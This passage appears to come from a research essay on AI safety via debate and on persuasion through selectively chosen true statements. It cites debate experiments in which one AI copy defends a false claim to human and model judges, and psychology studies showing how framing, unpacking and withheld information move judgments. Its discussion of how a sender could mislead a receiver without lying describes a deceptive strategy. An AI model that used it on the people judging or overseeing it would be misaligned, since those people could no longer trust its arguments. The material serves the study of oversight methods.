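People may benefit from debate more reliably than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology, with one copy always defending a false statement. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Hearing only one advocate didn't help, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions,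 but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

The results for models as judges were mixed. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may be due to chance. Both models were usually right before the debate began, so a persuasive false argument could change more of their answers from right to wrong than it could for the human judges.

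In these experiments, a debater can win through better evidence or more persuasive wording. The prompts in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) separate the two by fixing the evidence each debater cites and varying only the style. To study selective disclosure, researchers could instead give both debaters the same pool of proved statements in plain wording and let them choose only which ones to show.

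## Experiments on people shown true logical relations and arguments

Psychologists have tested how people respond to a different description of a case, a list of possibilities or a derivation when they are given no new facts about the case. People who can check a short derivation usually move towards the truth, but a different description, even a true one, can move them towards it or away from it.

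### Listing the ways something could happen

A death from an accident is a death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or some other accident. The two descriptions cover the same deaths, so coherent credences in them must be equal. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found that "unpacking" a possibility into its components raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions instead of events:

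judged P(H) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

Here H is the possibility in question, A is the alternative, and s is the support that each description brings to mind. Suppose "an accident" has a support of 2 and "a natural cause" has a support of 8, so the judged probability of an accident is 2/10, or 0.2. If naming drowning and electrocution raises the support for accidents to 3, the judged probability rises to 3/11, or about 0.27.

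Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 junior doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one. A sender who wanted a doctor to settle on gastroenteritis could avoid mentioning appendicitis.

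Treatment decisions changed too. The researchers described a patient with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named four other conditions.

The students may have taken the list as a hint about which conditions were worth considering. Redelmeier and colleagues answer this objection with two other results. They asked 52 expert physicians about a man who had had a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The average estimates added up to 164%, although the experts knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. But when 149 students estimated the probability either that the man would survive his hospital stay or that he would die during it, the averages added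 up to 99%. If being asked about an outcome made it seem more likely, this total should also have been over 100%. These results answer the objection well for the heart attack but less well for the brain scan, where the list was part of what a speaker had chosen to tell the students.

Random error could also explain part of the pattern. Suppose people estimate a probability by recalling cases, and misread each case with probability d. If the true probability is p, their average estimate is p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d. Estimates for two complementary events still add up to 1 on average, but estimates for four mutually exclusive events that cover every possibility add up to 1 + 2d. To reach 164%, the experts would have had to misread 32% of cases, which seems too many for error to be the whole explanation.

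### Choosing examples that lower an estimate

Unpacking doesn't always raise an estimate. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing typical examples made no difference and listing atypical ones lowered the judged probability. For instance, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". The researchers suggest that people think about the listed examples instead of the more typical ones that would otherwise come to mind. Tversky and Koehler's theory, as it stands, can't explain the lower estimates, because it assumes that each further example adds support or leaves it unchanged.

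Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which describing an event in more detail often made it seem less likely, especially when people could already easily think of the details. They attribute this to the difficulty of processing a longer description, which people take as a sign that the event is unlikely.

The variety of the examples also affects how likely people judge an event to be. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai) asked Italians to rate the likelihood of events such as a businessman travelling to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". Others read "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". The table converts their ratings into percentages. The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

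| Participants | Similar examples | Diverse examples | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 49.3% | 55.1% | 0.61 |
| 131 | 48.6% | 53.6% | 0.43 |
| 494 | 60.5% | 65.9% | 0.23 |

The difference stays between 5 and 6 percentage points. The effect size is smaller in the largest study mainly because each person there judged one event instead of twelve, so the answers varied more.

People who read about three eastern cities might think the question concerns only Eastern Europe, in which case a lower estimate would be correct. In a separate test with 102 people, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found such narrow readings for three of the twelve categories, but the difference in estimates was about as large for the other nine. They did not find the cause of this difference. Diverse examples led people to think of slightly more kinds of illness or car, but this did not account for their higher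 estimates.

In all these studies, the experimenters chose the wording and often predicted its effect, much as a sender would. But the participants already knew that pneumonia is a disease and that Warsaw is a European city, so they were not learning the consequences of a theorem. They could also have protected themselves with little computation. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described at a similar level of detail, and to spell out the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis.

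### Proofs short enough to check

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball therefore costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. The question contains everything needed to work this out, so a sender can correct the mistake without providing any new information about the bat or the ball.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave this puzzle and two similar ones to 42 students in Paris. After answering each puzzle, a student read an argument written by someone else who had tried it. The researchers then gave a harder puzzle to 215 people online. In it, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say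 it can't be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she is not, Paul is looking at her.

| Puzzle | Changed from wrong to right after a sound argument | Changed from right to wrong after an argument for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three short puzzles | 18 of 40 | 0 of 35 |
| Linda | 65 of 166 | 0 of 19 |
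| Linda, with arguments picked at random | 41 of 83 | 0 of 20 |

The figures for the short puzzles count answers instead of people, since each student solved three.

The sound argument might have persuaded people only because it sounded clever. To test this, Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which makes "cannot be determined" the correct answer. The argument about Linda's two possible states no longer supports "yes". Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly switched after reading that argument along with one for the right answer. In the original puzzle, 62 of the 65 people persuaded by the argument could explain why the answer was yes. Those who were most confident in their wrong answer were no less likely than others to change it.

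These results support the idea that a proof protects a receiver who can check it. They also come close to testing the effect of a misleading true fact. The usual argument for the wrong answer rests on the true premise that Linda's marital status isn't given, which had misled most participants without any sender. It didn't change the minds of any of the 39 people who had already found the proof, but they were the people best able to resist it.

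More than half of the people who had answered wrongly kept their answer after reading a complete one- or two-sentence proof. So a real receiver can be harder to persuade than a Bayesian, even when the sender is honest and the proof is easy. Discussion helps, since people can ask questions and hear the argument put another way. When 87 Swiss students worked on the Linda puzzle, 22% solved it alone and 63% gave the right answer after talking in small groups. All 11 groups with at least one member who had already solved it adopted the right answer.

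### How far a sound argument spreads

In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) tested whether people who accept a proof can pass it on. They divided 226 students in Lyon into twelve groups. Students in six groups could discuss the puzzles with their neighbours, and the others could only look at their neighbours' answers. The right answer spread quickly through discussion, even in a group where only 2 of 14 students began with it. Seeing answers without discussing them produced no faster improvement than working alone. In one discussion group nobody knew the right answer, and the group never reached it.

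In an online experiment with 423 people, participants read an argument about Linda, gave an answer and wrote an argument for it, which the researchers could show to someone else. After eight rounds, the arguments were as convincing as at the start, but the researchers had passed on only complete, correct arguments from people who had started with the wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows that people who understand a proof can restate it well. It doesn't test whether a proof would survive if people passed on whatever they liked.

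A further experiment with 295 people compared complete arguments with hints, such as the remark that Linda's marital status does not matter, which is true but leaves out the derivation. Among people who first gave the usual wrong answer, about 50% changed to the right one after a complete argument and 22% after a hint. Of the 26 people persuaded by a hint, 18 then wrote out a complete argument, so they had worked out the missing steps themselves.

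Claidière and colleagues also tried persuading people without an argument. Nobody changed their answer on hearing that 45 of 50 earlier participants had said "yes". When the experimenters told people that "yes" was correct, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it, compared with 78% when they also gave an argument. Few of those who accepted it without an argument could explain why it was correct. When the experimenters gave new participants the argument "the experimenters told us that was the right answer", it persuaded 4 of 28.

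The researchers built a simple model to extend these results to a larger population. In each generation, 10% of people find the proof alone. Each of the others hears one or more arguments from the previous generation, and if at least one is correct, accepts it and can restate it with probability T. If each person hears a single argument, the share p who know the proof settles where

p = 0.1 + 0.9 × T × p.

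With T = 0.5, p is only 18%. If each person hears three arguments, it rises to about 49%. But in the experiment with hints, only 33% of people who read a complete argument both accepted it and restated it fully. With T = 0.33, the share settles at 14% if each person hears one argument, and can't exceed 40% however many arguments people hear. So even a short proof may spread slowly when people can't discuss it. The model assumes that nobody who knows the proof abandons it, so it leaves out senders who try to mislead people.

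### Where the right argument does not always win

Sound arguments had a smaller advantage on a problem about buying and selling that Trouche and colleagues gave to ten-year-olds. Only 8 of the 13 groups with at least one correct member adopted the right answer, compared with 14 of 15 on two other arithmetic problems. On this problem, confident children with the wrong answer often persuaded the rest of their group.

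The researchers adapted it from a puzzle about a horse trader. In the usual version, he buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it again for $90. He makes $20, because he spends $140 and receives $160. A tempting argument gives $10 by counting a $10 gain, a $10 loss from buying the horse back for more than he had sold it for, and another $10 gain. He did pay $10 more to get the horse back, but counting that as a separate loss is a mistake, because the second gain is already calculated from the $80 he paid. So a true comparison between two prices can mislead someone who doesn't see which comparisons belong in the total.

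People also do worse when they lack the concepts needed to check an argument. Trouche and his co-authors cite a study in which 13-year-olds gave more wrong answers to a physics problem about rotation after discussing it. In another study, participants found arguments for the standard answer to base-rate problems no more convincing than arguments against it. Experts had also disagreed about some of those problems.

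The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion improves performance when group members disagree but share incentives. The puzzle-solving groups shared incentives because everyone wanted the right answer. Their success is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a group included a sender who gains from a wrong answer.

### Searches that give clearer evidence when they succeed

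Someone who finds the proof about Linda knows the answer, but someone who finds nothing may not know whether to keep looking. *Rational Polarization* (2023), by the philosopher Kevin Dorst, bases an account of polarization on this asymmetry. In his experiment, a coin toss determined whether a string of letters with gaps, such as P_A_ET, could be completed to make a word. Heads meant that there was a word for some participants, and tails did for others. Participants looked briefly at each string and then gave their credence that the coin had landed heads.

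A participant who thinks of "planet" knows that there is a word, while one who thinks of nothing may have missed it. On average, participants were more confident in heads when heads meant there was a word than when tails meant there was one. The two groups' opinions diverged more than those of groups in a comparison task who drew marbles from urns, where it was clearer what each result meant.

Dorst argues that this drift can be rational. Suppose half the strings have a word, and a receiver finds half of those words. When she finds one, her credence that there is a word goes to 1. When she misses one, the string may still look promising enough to justify a credence of 2/3, while a string with no word justifies 1/3. Her average credence is then

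¼ × 1 + ¼ × ⅔ + ½ × ⅓ = 7/12,

or 58%, although she knew beforehand that half the strings had a word. Yet looking serves her well. If she bets at even odds on whether each string has a word, she bets correctly every time.

A Bayesian can reply that she should condition on having found nothing. Her credence would then be 1/3 whenever she found no word, and her average credence would be ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = ½. Another objection is that she could notice her own credence. If it is 2/3 only when she has missed a word, noticing that it is 2/3 should make her certain that there is one. Dorst's answer depends on her being unable to tell exactly what credence the string supports, just as the person who glanced at an unmarked clock couldn't tell exactly what she had learned.

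The experiment is better evidence that people drift than that the drift is rational. Someone who learned nothing from failure and stayed at 1/2 would have an average credence of ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ½, or 62.5%, which is also too high. We can't distinguish this ordinary mistake from the response that Dorst defends by looking at average credences alone.

The drift can also do more harm when the receiver combines many answers. Suppose a sender gives her 100 strings for which heads means a word, and her credences follow the example exactly. She expects about 58 heads. If she treats the strings as independent, she is about 97% sure that more than half the coins landed heads, although the chance of this was only 46% before she looked. She could correct herself by counting, but only if she knows how often her searches succeed. If she knows that she finds half the words and she found 25, her best estimate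 is 50 heads.

A sender could use this effect by choosing what the receiver searches for, without hiding anything or even knowing the answers. Dorst applies the same reasoning to arguments, since finding a flaw is clearer evidence than failing to find one. The sender could invite her to look for flaws only in his opponents' arguments.

### Experiments with a sender who can stay silent

None of these studies of puzzles and word searches paid a sender to mislead a receiver by choosing among true derivations. The economists Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran a simpler version in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). The sender saw a single secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The sender earned more when the receiver's guess was higher, and the receiver earned more by guessing accurately.

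Senders tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones. Receivers without repeated feedback were not suspicious enough of silence, so the predicted unravelling was incomplete. This supports the assumption that many people underreact to what a sender leaves out, even when the possible messages are few and everyone knows the rules. But the receiver could not have worked out the withheld number herself. If it were the sixth decimal digit of √118, she could calculate it, and experimenters would also have to measure whether the sender's silence led her to do so.
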